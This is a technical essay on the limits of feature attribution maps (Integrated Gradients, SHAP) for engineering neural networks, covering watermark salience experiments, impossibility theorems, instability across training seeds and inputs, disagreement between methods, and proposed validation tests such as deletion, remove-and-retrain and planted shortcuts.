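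Wilming and colleagues show that some methods give suppressors a score of zero. One scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the sensor example, the output is the load, which is unrelated to the drift, so the drift sensor scores zero. These methods use the statistics of the data as well as the model, and the proofs cover only a linear problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes more broadly that a method that credits suppressors can't settle questions about cause or confounding. For example, turning down the drift sensor would change the model's output but not the load on the machine.

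*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP and several other methods failed to dismiss suppressors in simulated data. The practical effect is hard to estimate, according to the paper, and probably varies between fields. It recommends that users run simulations with realistic data from their own field for which they know the correct answer.

### One watermark in three roles

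Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, set out to measure what most determines the scores in practice. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a translucent watermark, brighter than its surroundings, to create three training sets:

- In the confounded set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, so it was a usable shortcut.
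- In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it carried no information about the animal. A network might still learn to subtract it from the picture, in which case it would be a suppressor.
- In the third set, no image had it.

The researchers trained convolutional networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. They scored the networks by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

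| Training set | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The scores of the networks trained on the confounded set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog, so these networks had learned to rely on the watermark. The networks trained on the balanced set performed equally well everywhere. If attribution maps can expose such shortcuts, the maps of the two groups should differ clearly.

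To compare them, Clark and colleagues defined the relative importance of the watermark (RIW):

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average absolute score of a watermark pixel}}{\text{average absolute score of a pixel in the whole image}}$$

The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12 per cent, so an RIW of 2 means that it receives about 24 per cent of the total. They computed RIW for every test image twice, once with the watermark and once without it. In the version without it, they scored the area where the watermark would have been. The averages for the cat images were:

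| Training set | Integrated Gradients, with watermark | Integrated Gradients, without | GradientSHAP, with watermark | GradientSHAP, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.89 | 1.11 | 1.87 | 1.10 |
| Balanced | 1.72 | 1.03 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| No watermark | 2.44 | 1.17 | 2.38 | 1.16 |

The watermark stood out in every case, most strongly for the networks trained without it. Across the three groups, its presence in the test image explained 64 per cent of the variation in RIW for Integrated Gradients and 63 per cent for GradientSHAP. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2 per cent of the total variation for both methods, or about 7 per cent of the variation not due to the watermark's presence. When the researchers included the networks trained without watermarks, the training set explained 11 per cent of the total for Integrated Gradients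 and 10 per cent for GradientSHAP.

The images without a watermark also count against the usual interpretation. In the confounded set, a missing watermark indicated a cat about as strongly as a visible one indicated a dog, and the watermark always appeared in the same place. If the scores reflected how informative an area was, that area should have stood out even when it was empty, but its RIW was only 1.11. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

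The researchers attribute this to salience, meaning how strongly a structure stands out in the input itself. They ran a Laplace filter over the same images, which adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel, so it returns zero in uniform areas and large values at edges. The filter doesn't use the network at all, yet its average RIW on the cat images rose from 1.07 to 1.79 when the watermark was present, much like the scores of the attribution methods. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) had already found in *XAI-TRIS* that popular methods often locate the informative parts of synthetic images no better than edge filters, or even random scores.

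### Bright pixels and a reference of zeros

In a second version of the experiment, Clark and colleagues inverted the coding so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and retrained the networks. The pictures were otherwise the same, and the networks learned the shortcut again. But with GradientSHAP, the watermark now lowered the RIW for every training set. With Integrated Gradients, it lowered the RIW for the confounded and balanced sets and made no visible difference for the third. The Laplace filter, which gives the same absolute values under either coding, still responded strongly to the watermark. Edges alone therefore can't explain the scores of GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients, which depended heavily on the numerical values of the pixels.

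Much of this follows from the formula. The researchers used a reference of zeros for GradientSHAP and kept the software's default, also zeros, for Integrated Gradients. Each pixel's score is therefore multiplied by the pixel's own value, so a bright watermark tends to score higher under the normal coding and lower under the inverted one. Because both methods used only this one reference, their near-identical figures count as one finding. A different reference, such as the same photograph without the watermark, might have given a different result.

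In a companion experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened or lightened whole images of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods, including Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, gave the lightness channel a larger share of the credit when the test image was lighter, whatever the networks had learned about lightness. Only deconvolution, an older method, behaved as users would hope, giving lightness extra credit only when it had been informative in training.

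Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mostly on low-level properties of the test image and are largely independent of the model. The measurements don't establish that independence, because RIW uses absolute values and so discards the signs, which Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP got right in the task with circles and squares. Suppose two watermark pixels score +5 and +5 in one network, pushing the prediction towards "dog", and +5 and −5 in another, cancelling out. Both networks get the same RIW. The signed total over the watermark might have separated the confounded networks from the balanced ones.

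The watermarks also affected the predictions of networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded images, so some attribution to the watermark was warranted. RIW doesn't separate warranted attribution from unwarranted. The study is therefore strong evidence that a highlighted feature need not be informative about the target, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent what the networks compute. Even so, a reader could not have used unsigned heat maps, the kind many papers print, to tell which networks had learned the shortcut.

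The researchers acknowledge that they used one standard type of convolutional network, studied ordinary photographs, and left the methods at their default settings. They defend the default settings by arguing that tuning a method requires the correct map, which users normally don't have. They controlled only the watermark and the lightness, so the animals themselves may have received as much credit or more. They also accept that the training made some difference and that information and novelty can both add to a feature's score.

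Both experiments were classification tasks, and a network that predicts stiffness might behave differently, but the concern about salience applies especially to images of materials. Clark and colleagues warn that explanations may look successful because the informative structure is also conspicuous, as with lesions in brain scans, and they want benchmarks in which the informative parts blend into the background. A comparable test for composites could use simulated cross-sections, with stiff fibres shown as bright in half the images and dark in the other half, and a small mark in the corner showing which coding applies. Maps that reflected the mechanics would highlight the fibres under both codings.

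## Proved limits and the stability of maps

Clark and colleagues tested one standard type of network on ordinary photographs, so maps might do better on other networks or data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) settled part of that question for a whole class of networks. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, they proved that methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This holds even when a map has no numerical error. Separately, maps vary in practice with the method, small changes to the input and the random numbers used in each training run.

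### One score, two opposite behaviours

Suppose a network predicts the strength of a mixture from a single input $x$, the amount of an additive on a scale from 0 to 1, and has learned the function

$$f(x) = 4x(1-x)$$

The strength rises to a peak of 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls, because too much additive weakens the mixture. For a reference of 0 and an input of 0.75, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(0.75) - f(0) = 0.75$ because there is only one input to credit, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP both return +0.75. Raising $x$ to 0.85 lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.51, though an engineer might conclude from the positive attribution that more additive would make the mixture stronger.

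The score is correct, because going from no additive to 0.75 raises the prediction by 0.75 overall. But it doesn't show that the prediction rose to 1 on the way and has been falling since.

A second network might have learned $g(x) = x$. At $x = 0.75$ it gives the same prediction, 0.75, and the same attribution, +0.75, but raising $x$ to 0.85 raises its output to 0.85. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which network it came from, and so cannot tell whether more additive would help.

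### What the theorem assumes and what it proves

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a map as a test with a yes-or-no answer. An engineer asks a question about the network's behaviour near a particular input, such as whether a little more additive would raise the prediction, and answers it from the scores. The true-positive rate is how often the engineer says yes when the answer is yes, and the false-positive rate is how often the engineer says yes when the answer is no. Someone who ignored the map and tossed a fair coin would have 50 per cent for both rates, and a biased coin would change both equally. A useful test therefore needs a true-positive rate above its false-positive rate.

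The theorem says that no rule for reading the map can guarantee this across the whole class of networks:

$$\min_{f\,:\,\text{truth is yes}} P(\text{answer yes}) \;\le\; \max_{f\,:\,\text{truth is no}} P(\text{answer yes})$$

The two additive networks, $f$ and $g$, both have a score of +0.75, so any rule based only on the score treats them alike. If the rule outputs "more additive helps" with probability $p$, it is right about $g$ with probability $p$ and about $f$ with probability $1 - p$. Its average accuracy over the two networks is therefore 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip.

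The theorem requires a complete and linear attribution method. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal filling both qualify, but the result does not extend to conditional SHAP. The class of networks must also be moderately rich, so that a network can behave one way near the explained input and another way further away. Piecewise linear functions, including ReLU networks, can do this if they have enough pieces. The reference must lie outside the neighbourhood in question, because otherwise completeness would give some information about the network's behaviour there.

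The idea of the proof is to build two networks with the same map and opposite behaviour:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input, whether rising, falling or flat.
2. Leave that part of the function alone and change the rest until the output at the reference gives the score you want. If $f$ kept its shape around 0.75 but had an output of 1.5 at $x = 0$, its score would be −0.75 instead of +0.75.
3. Repeat this for each feature, using a function that is a sum of one-feature terms. Both methods credit each feature with the change in its own term, so the features don't interfere with one another.

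Any local behaviour can therefore go with any set of scores, and the scores alone are no guide to it.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish that the map of a typical trained network is random. One could object that training rarely produces the awkward functions in the proof, and this objection is partly justified for simple tasks. When a network is nearly linear between the reference and the input, the score divided by the change in the input is close to the network's sensitivity. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which aren't rich enough. A network that had learned only the almost linear relation between fibre volume fraction and Young's modulus would therefore probably have an informative map. However, the engineer couldn't tell from the map that the network was nearly linear, and would have to know this beforehand. For the additive, the same division gives a sensitivity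 of +1, while the true value at $x = 0.75$ is −2.

Such awkward functions are common in materials engineering, where properties often peak at an intermediate amount. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained convolutional networks and found results close to chance.

### Which engineering questions it affects

The theorem concerns questions like "what happens if I change this feature?" One example is algorithmic recourse, the search for an input change that would improve the output. An engineer who looks for "weak links" in a porous metal is searching for recourse in this sense.

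Looking for a shortcut can also involve such a question, for instance whether a slightly brighter microscope lamp would change the predicted stiffness. Here the map can mislead in both directions. At $x = 1$ the additive network's output is 0, the same as at the reference, so the attribution is zero. Yet lowering $x$ to 0.9 would raise the output to 0.36. A blank region on a map is therefore not evidence that the network ignores that region. Conversely, a feature in a saturated network can have a high score even though small changes to it don't change the output.

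The theorem does not cover how a method divides the difference between a prediction and the prediction at the reference, which is what completeness concerns. An engineer who wants to know why the model predicted 2 GPa more for one specimen than for another can still use the scores to break down that difference, with the second specimen as the reference. With a single feature, the score is also the amount the prediction would change if that feature returned fully to its reference value. With several interacting features, only the total of the scores can be read this way, as the change if all the features returned to their reference values.

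### Asking the network directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. For the additive, one extra run at $x = 0.85$ is enough to resolve the question that remained after the attribution.

More complicated questions need more runs, but often not many. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether small changes in lighting can move a stiffness prediction by more than 0.2 GPa. If 5 per cent of the possible changes would do so, $n$ random trials all miss them with probability $0.95^n$, which is below 5 per cent after 59 trials. This is within the 20 to 300 gradient computations that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for a single Integrated Gradients map, and the trials test the engineer's question directly instead of a related one. Rarer failures take more trials, about 3,000 if only one change in a thousand has this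 effect.

The engineer also has to decide what counts as a change. Brightening one pixel is easy but corresponds to no physical change in the material, such as a thicker fibre, which would require drawing a new image. The engineer can produce an attribution map without this extra work, but the work is part of stating the question properly.

### Objections to Shapley values as importance

Some papers before the impossibility theorem had criticized SHAP in particular. Kumar and colleagues (2020) objected to any use of Shapley values as measures of feature importance. Conditional and marginal filling both have faults, and they argue that fixing these faults adds complications, such as the need to know which features cause which. They also doubt that Shapley values give people what they want from an explanation, such as knowing what to change.

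Another of their concerns is that an average over coalitions means little when features interact. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs, each measured as a departure from its average:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$$

If only one input is known, the other averages zero, and so does the output. Each input therefore adds nothing when it comes first and the whole output when it comes second, so each gets half the credit. For $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the output is 1 and both inputs score 0.5. An extreme reading paired with a negligible one thus gets the same scores as two ordinary readings of $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

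Importance also depends on how many channels carry the same information. Let an output be 6 units from temperature plus 4 from pressure, with a reference of zero. Temperature ranks first. If the machine has two identical temperature sensors and the network gives half the weight to each, the scores become 3, 3 and 4, and pressure ranks first. Nothing about the machine or the prediction has changed. (Integrated Gradients would give the same scores.)

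Sundararajan and Najmi added the objection that Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen how to fill in missing features. In response, they proposed the baseline version, with its own set of axioms, as a way to use Shapley values with a clear meaning.

Chen and colleagues defend having different kinds of Shapley values, since marginal and conditional values suit different purposes. This is a good reply to the objection that Shapley values are ambiguous, but the values still don't show what changing an input would do.

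SHAP also has some favourable results on physical systems. In *Model-Agnostic Machine Learning Explainability for Regression Tasks in Physical Systems*, Grosche (2021) applied it to a numerical simulation of the Duffing oscillator, a damped and periodically driven mass on a nonlinear spring, and to neural networks that imitated the oscillator. SHAP reliably identified an irrelevant feature he had added to the training data, and he concluded that SHAP gave realistic importances. Adding highly correlated features affected the explanations of the networks but not those of the simulation. The simulation's equations fix how it uses each input, whereas a network can weight correlated inputs in many ways.

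### Training the same network again

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different networks. If their predictions are equally good but their maps differ, an engineer who trained only one network may have interpreted a pattern that came from the seed.

Karamov and Karamov (2026) checked this with five seeds in *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning*. Pressing a small diamond tip into steel gives a hardness reading that is too high when the dent is shallow. They trained models on 703 indentations of three steels to predict, from a single shallow dent, the steel's hardness under the highest test load. They computed SHAP values for 79 further indentations of those steels. Most of the models used 21 quantities from the curve of load against depth. These inputs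 are tabular data, not images, and none of the models was convolutional.

| Model | Error on the same steels (GPa) | Error on a new steel (%) | Leading inputs over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.187 | 10.2 | The same three each time, with 87% of the attribution |
| Fully connected network | 0.213 | 4.3 | Ranking varied more |
| Physics-constrained network | 0.231 | 4.8 | The same two always among the top three |

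The random forest had very stable leading inputs and the lowest error of these three models on familiar steels, but its error on a new steel was more than twice that of either network. The sample is small, with three training steels and one new one, but it shows that a model with a stable explanation can transfer badly. Repeating a map over several seeds tests whether the map is an accident of one training run, but not whether the model has learned something that holds elsewhere.

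The physics-constrained network predicts a correction to the measured hardness, and its attributions can be compared with the results of retraining without some of the inputs. The depth of the dent received 28 per cent of the attribution for the correction. Retraining without it nearly doubled the error on the new steel, from 4.8 to 9.3 per cent. The exponent that describes the shape of the loading curve came second with 18 per cent. Removing it along with another shape exponent raised the error only to 5.1 per cent, which is within the variation between seeds. The trained network may well have relied on the exponent, while a network retrained without it could get the same information from other inputs. Karamov and Karamov therefore interpret SHAP scores for groups of related inputs and warn that the scores are not evidence of a physical mechanism.

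A convolutional network has even more freedom in which inputs it relies on, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. Two training runs could produce one network that measures fibre area from the fibres' right-hand edges and another that uses their left-hand edges. Their predictions would agree on whole fibres, and each map could correctly show what its network used, but the two maps would highlight opposite edges.

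Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together in proportion. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up. Suppose one network gives two matching sensors weights of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. A faithful ranking would have to reverse between the two networks, so it could not be stable. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, although they report checking its theorems by machine. Readers can easily verify the basic conflict from the sensor example.

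They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, which would give the two sensors equal scores. Zingaro and colleagues similarly averaged Integrated Gradients maps over 20 networks. Because Integrated Gradients is linear, the average of the maps is exactly the map of the networks' average prediction, as long as the networks share a reference. The average map is the right one to use if the engineer will use that average prediction. If the engineer will use only one of the networks, the average may describe none of them well, and the spread between the maps is more informative.

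### Small changes to the input

A map can also change when the network stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) searched for barely visible changes to photographs that would alter the map but not the predicted class. They found changes that produced very different maps, including maps from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the method behind Deep SHAP. Because they searched for damaging changes, their result does not measure how much a map would vary between two ordinary micrographs of one specimen.

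An abrupt change in a map is sometimes correct. In the two-link chain, Integrated Gradients moves all the credit to the other link as soon as that link becomes the weaker one. The Shapley values barely change, which makes them more stable but makes it harder to see that the weaker link has switched.

When the question is what to change, a score sometimes cannot be both stable and useful. Suppose an engineer wants to bring the output of $4x(1-x)$ down to 0.96, which it reaches at $x = 0.4$ and $x = 0.6$. The smallest change that does this is to decrease $x$ if it starts at 0.49, but to increase it if it starts at 0.51. A score whose sign always indicated the smaller change would have to switch sign between those two inputs, although their outputs are identical. If the score varied smoothly, it would be zero at the peak and give no direction there. Steady maps are therefore not a sufficient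 reason to choose a method.

### When two methods disagree

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) compared Integrated Gradients and SHAP on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*. An LSTM network recognised faults from 53 measurements and valve settings. The researchers averaged each method's attribution scores over the first 100 samples after each fault began, then normalised them to compare the two methods.

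For a fault in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, both methods had the same three variables at the top:

| Variable | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water valve | 5.01 | 4.00 |
| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 |
| Temperature of the cooling water leaving the reactor | 2.11 | 0.65 |
| Total feed valve | −1.24 | 0.39 |

Even here the methods disagreed on which variable came first, and they ranked the total feed valve quite differently. For a fault in the feed composition, the top two variables were the temperature and flow of the reactor's cooling water under Integrated Gradients, but the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water under SHAP. The network recognised both faults with 99 per cent accuracy, so the disagreement could not be detected from its accuracy. The methods also differed on three other faults.

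Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative for the feed fault because the variables it picked out departed further from normal operation. This criterion measures how plausible an explanation is, but a variable can depart far from normal without influencing the network. All four variables changed noticeably during the fault. The researchers could have held each one at its normal value to see which of them altered the network's decision.

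*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP, on tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed, and data scientists often resolved the conflicts with improvised rules of thumb.

Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of the maps is wrong. Consider the function

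$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2^3 + 0.3x_1$$

with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the first term 1 to 3 and gives total scores of 0.55 and 0.75. Shapley values split it evenly and give 0.8 and 0.5. The two methods rank the inputs in opposite orders, and both are exact. What the disagreement reveals is that the inputs interact, because the methods give identical scores for any function that is a sum of one-feature terms.

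That inference is sound only if both methods explain the same output with the same features and reference, and their numerical errors are small. An engineer who finds a disagreement should therefore compare the settings first, then recompute both maps with more steps or samples. If the maps still differ, and the SHAP estimator approaches true Shapley values, the network combines the inputs in a way that one score per input can't describe. Changing the disputed inputs together and separately would show how they interact. With Deep SHAP, the difference may also come from its approximate chain rule.

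### Why agreement is weak confirmation

Raaghav and colleagues appeal to agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and such agreement makes a programming error less likely. When both methods' scores are exact and use the same reference, close agreement also suggests that interactions matter little for that prediction. It doesn't prove this, because both methods split the interaction term $x_1x_2$ evenly between the two inputs.

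Agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right, because they share most of their construction and the impossibility theorem covers both. On $4x(1-x)$ both give +0.75, which would mislead an engineer who wanted to know whether to increase $x$. Evidence of a different kind, such as how the network's output responds when someone changes the input, would tell the engineer more than a third or fourth attribution method.

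### Maps from a supplier

A developer can alter a network's attribution maps without altering its predictions on ordinary data. This matters most when the person presenting the maps has a stake in how they look, such as a supplier who uses them to reassure a customer buying a surrogate model or a bearing monitor.

A supplier may choose a misleading map in good faith. Two methods, three references and five seeds give 30 maps of the same specimen, and the supplier may simply prefer the one that makes most sense. If each map had a 10 per cent chance of looking right by accident, and the maps were independent, the chance of at least one such map would be 96 per cent. Maps of one specimen resemble each other, so the true chance would be lower, but the customer can't work it out without knowing how many maps the supplier discarded.

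A customer can reduce this risk by choosing the specimens and agreeing on the method, reference and software settings before the supplier computes anything. Access to the model is better still, and the supplier can provide it without revealing the weights, because a service that returns only predictions is enough for Kernel SHAP and direct queries. The customer could then submit the same micrograph at several brightness levels, or recordings from a healthy bearing at different speeds, and compare the predictions without relying on the supplier's choice of map.

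## Further tests needed before a map counts as evidence

If a map assigns credit to the pixels around the fibres of a composite, the prediction may depend on those pixels more than on others. To test this hypothesis, an engineer has to decide what result would refute it and then look for that result. Most of the tests below need only a trained network and some computing time.

### Deleting what the map highlights

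The test that takes the least computation is to replace the highlighted pixels, run the same network again and record how much the prediction changes. Each altered image takes one run. A fair test also replaces an equal number of random pixels for comparison, because almost any damage to an image changes a prediction. If replacing the highlighted pixels changes the prediction more, the map marks pixels that this network responds to.

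Testing a map by deleting pixels has a weakness, because the network has never seen damaged images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on ImageNet photographs. A standard classifier was right on 76.68 per cent of intact photographs but only 0.5 per cent after the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Much of the information therefore remained, and the original network had failed largely because the damaged photographs were unfamiliar.

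In a composite, an engineer can avoid damaged images by replacing whole fibres with matrix, so that the result is still a possible microstructure. A cross-section like those of Raaghav and colleagues holds about 318 fibres at a volume fraction of 40 per cent. Deleting either the 30 fibres with the highest attribution or 30 random fibres of the same size lowers the fraction to about 36 per cent. A network that only measured fibre area would predict the same yield strength for both structures. Simulating both takes about four minutes and gives the true difference. If the network's predicted differences track the simulated ones over many such pairs, it has learned something about fibre arrangement.

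Even a clear pass doesn't show that the highlighted feature is informative about the target. The drift sensor, for example, reads 3 kN on one day and 8 kN on another while the load stays at 10 kN. If an engineer replaces its reading with the average, 5.5 kN, the model returns 7.5 and 12.5 kN. Accuracy falls, so the test marks the sensor as important, although it contains no information about the load. *Explainable AI needs formalization* makes this objection to both deletion and retraining tests.

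### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain to deal with the unfamiliar images:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from random starting weights on the altered images, five for each percentage.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion.

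The full study needed 540 altered datasets. Raaghav and colleagues' stiffness network takes about an hour to train, so testing one attribution method at five percentages would take about 25 hours. Adding random deletion and an edge filter as controls would bring the total to about three days.

Integrated Gradients did badly, because deleting its top-ranked pixels harmed the retrained networks less than deleting random pixels did, at every percentage and on all three photograph collections. Two settings may have worsened its result. The researchers used only 25 steps and ranked pixels by their unsquared scores. Swain and Singhi found large numerical errors at 32 steps on another network. Squaring the scores before ranking, which moves strongly negative pixels towards the top, made the method slightly better than random.

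The remove-and-retrain test tends to favour some maps over others. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on small photographs didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels chosen by Deep SHAP or Integrated Gradients were removed. Smoothing another method's maps was enough to improve its result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a new network can compensate for scattered missing pixels more easily than for a solid missing block.

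Remove-and-retrain also measures a series of new networks, whereas *GANMEX* (2020) points out that deletion measures one particular network. In an artificial example from Hooker and colleagues, four of 16 inputs contain a signal, and all 16 share a common source of noise. The researchers deleted the 12 inputs without a signal first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they reached the four informative inputs. They treat the early fall as misleading, but it correctly showed that the original model depended on the 12 inputs, which it used as suppressors to cancel the shared noise. The retraining result was also correct, because a new model could do without those inputs.

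In images of composites, the size of the deleted area can reveal the stiffness. If a map highlights every fibre pixel and an engineer turns them all grey, a new network trained on the altered images can measure the grey area and predict stiffness as well as before. The unchanged accuracy would wrongly suggest that the original network didn't need the fibres. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several studies have found problems with filling deleted pixels with a fixed value.

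Retraining is more useful for deciding which measurements a model needs. Ismaili and colleagues removed groups of atmospheric variables and retrained their network each time, a method they call computationally demanding but robust. They then used SHAP, which takes less computation, to study whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction.

### Comparing with an edge filter and an untrained network

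An edge filter takes a fraction of a second per image, and a copy of the network with random weights needs only one extra map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, keeping the others fixed, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

Differing from both controls is only a minimum requirement for a map. In a composite, a close match with the edge filter is hard to interpret because a correct map might also follow the fibre boundaries.

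A better comparison is to run the deletion test on the controls too. An engineer can delete pixels once in order of edge strength and once in order of attribution, and see which order changes the prediction more. If deleting by edge strength changes it as much, the map adds nothing about what the network relies on beyond what the image already suggested.

### Planting a shortcut

Planting a shortcut in the training images tests whether a reader could find one in the maps. An engineer could train several stiffness networks on images with a small square added to the corner. The square's brightness would follow the specimen's stiffness for half the networks and be random for the other half. Changing the square in test images would confirm which networks depend on it. A colleague who doesn't know which network is which would then try to sort them by their maps. Training five networks of each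 kind would take about ten hours.

The results measure how strong the maps are as evidence. Suppose the colleague flags 80 per cent of the networks with the shortcut and 20 per cent of those without it. If an engineer initially put the chance of such a shortcut in a new network at 10 per cent, that chance would rise to 31 per cent if the colleague flagged the network and fall to about 3 per cent if not. If the colleague flagged both groups equally often, the chance would stay at 10 per cent either way. The watermark maps of Clark and colleagues come close to that case, because they highlighted the watermark whether or not it had been informative.

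Testing ten networks gives only rough rates, and those rates apply only to shortcuts like the planted one. Adebayo and colleagues found no method that reliably exposed a blurred background, so the engineer should also plant a diffuse shortcut, such as a change in overall brightness.

### Changing the conditions

An engineer can test a network under shifted conditions without a map, by collecting or generating data in which a suspected shortcut no longer accompanies the target and measuring the accuracy again. In their lightness experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs in one training set. The resulting networks had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images but 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Networks trained without that link scored about 0.89 on both sets of images.

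Changing the brightness of a micrograph takes little work, because the specimen's stiffness stays the same and doesn't need to be measured again. Recording bearings at a new speed requires a test rig and bearings in known condition. Passing either test shows that the network stays accurate under that particular change, but not why, and gives little evidence about other changes.

Engineers can use a map to help decide what to vary, but they should also draw on their knowledge of the equipment, since the map may not show the shortcut that matters.

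### A proposed mirror test

The mirror test and the radius test that follows are proposals for networks like those of Raaghav and colleagues, not published experiments. Mirroring a cross-section from left to right leaves its simulated modulus and yield strength unchanged. If $M$ stands for mirroring, $f$ for the network and $A$ for its attribution map, a network that respects this symmetry should satisfy

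$$f(Mx) = f(x), \qquad A(Mx) = M\,A(x)$$

When an input image is mirrored, the prediction should stay the same and the map should flip. To test this, an engineer would mirror the reference input and all 790 or so test images, compare the change in each prediction with the network's usual error, then flip the new maps back and correlate them with the originals. If the SHAP estimator uses random sampling, repeated runs on one image show how much difference to expect from chance. The test takes little computing and no new simulations.

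If mirroring the input changed the predictions greatly, the network would be relying on a left-right difference that has no counterpart in the simulated properties. If the predictions agreed but the credit stayed in the top-right quadrant of the fibres, that would weaken the suggestion that this quadrant yields late. A network that counts right-hand edges would produce this result, because mirroring doesn't change the count. If the credit moved to the top left instead, it would be following the structure, and a mechanical explanation would remain possible.

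Fibre area and total perimeter are the same in both images, so the mirror test can't tell which of them the network uses.

### A proposed radius test

If all fibres have radius $r$ and fill a share $V$ of a square of side $L$, their total perimeter is

$$P = \frac{2VL^2}{r}$$

Halving the radius at a fixed volume fraction therefore doubles the perimeter. The properties should hardly change, because the simulation has no built-in length scale. A square with half-size fibres is equivalent to a larger square with ordinary fibres, drawn at half the size. (A real composite might behave differently, since doubling the perimeter also doubles the bonded surface.)

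These cross-sections, all 25.8 micrometres wide, separate the possible explanations:

| Cross-section | Fibre radius (µm) | Number of fibres | Total perimeter (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 40% fibre | 0.516 | 318 | 1,030 |
| Small fibres, 40% | 0.258 | 1,273 | 2,060 |
| Small fibres, 20% | 0.258 | 637 | 1,030 |
| Mixed sizes, 40% | 0.258 and 0.774 | 318 and 106 | 1,030 |

The engineer would first compare the network's predictions for the two 40 per cent structures with uniform fibres. Nearly equal predictions would count strongly against reliance on perimeter. Different predictions could mean that the network relies on perimeter, or that it responds badly to fibres smaller than any in its training data. A perimeter of 2,060 micrometres is also far above the training maximum of about 1,140.

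The other two structures help resolve this. Small fibres at 20 per cent have the same perimeter as ordinary fibres at 40 per cent, so a network that relied entirely on perimeter would predict the properties of a composite with twice as much fibre. The mixed structure contains small fibres but has the ordinary area and perimeter, so a perimeter-based network should predict its properties correctly, while one that fails on unfamiliar fibre sizes should make errors.

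New simulations would supply the true values for all of these structures. To keep the same relative accuracy, the elements must shrink with the fibres, so each run needs four times as many elements and might take eight minutes instead of two. The engineer should also check that the images still show the intended fibre fraction, because each small fibre covers only a quarter as many pixels.

As a second check, the engineer would retrain the networks after adding mixed structures at every volume fraction, with three small fibres for each large one. The training data would then include small fibres, but perimeter would still rise in step with area. If the new networks still failed on structures with only small fibres, unfamiliarity with small fibres could not be the main cause, and reliance on perimeter would be the likely one. If the errors disappeared, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation.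 Several training runs are necessary because each new network could learn a different rule. Once the cause is clear, training on structures whose fibre radius varies independently of volume fraction should correct either problem.

### Choosing the purpose before the method

Each of these tests begins with a question about the network, whereas many studies choose an attribution method first and look for a question afterwards. Haufe and colleagues criticise this order in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They argue that popular methods often come without a statement of the problem they solve, so "importance" ends up meaning whatever the algorithm measures. They propose asking users what they need to know, stating that need as a formal problem, and only then designing a method. Theoretical analysis and tests with known answers would follow, and improvements such as greater stability would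 come last.

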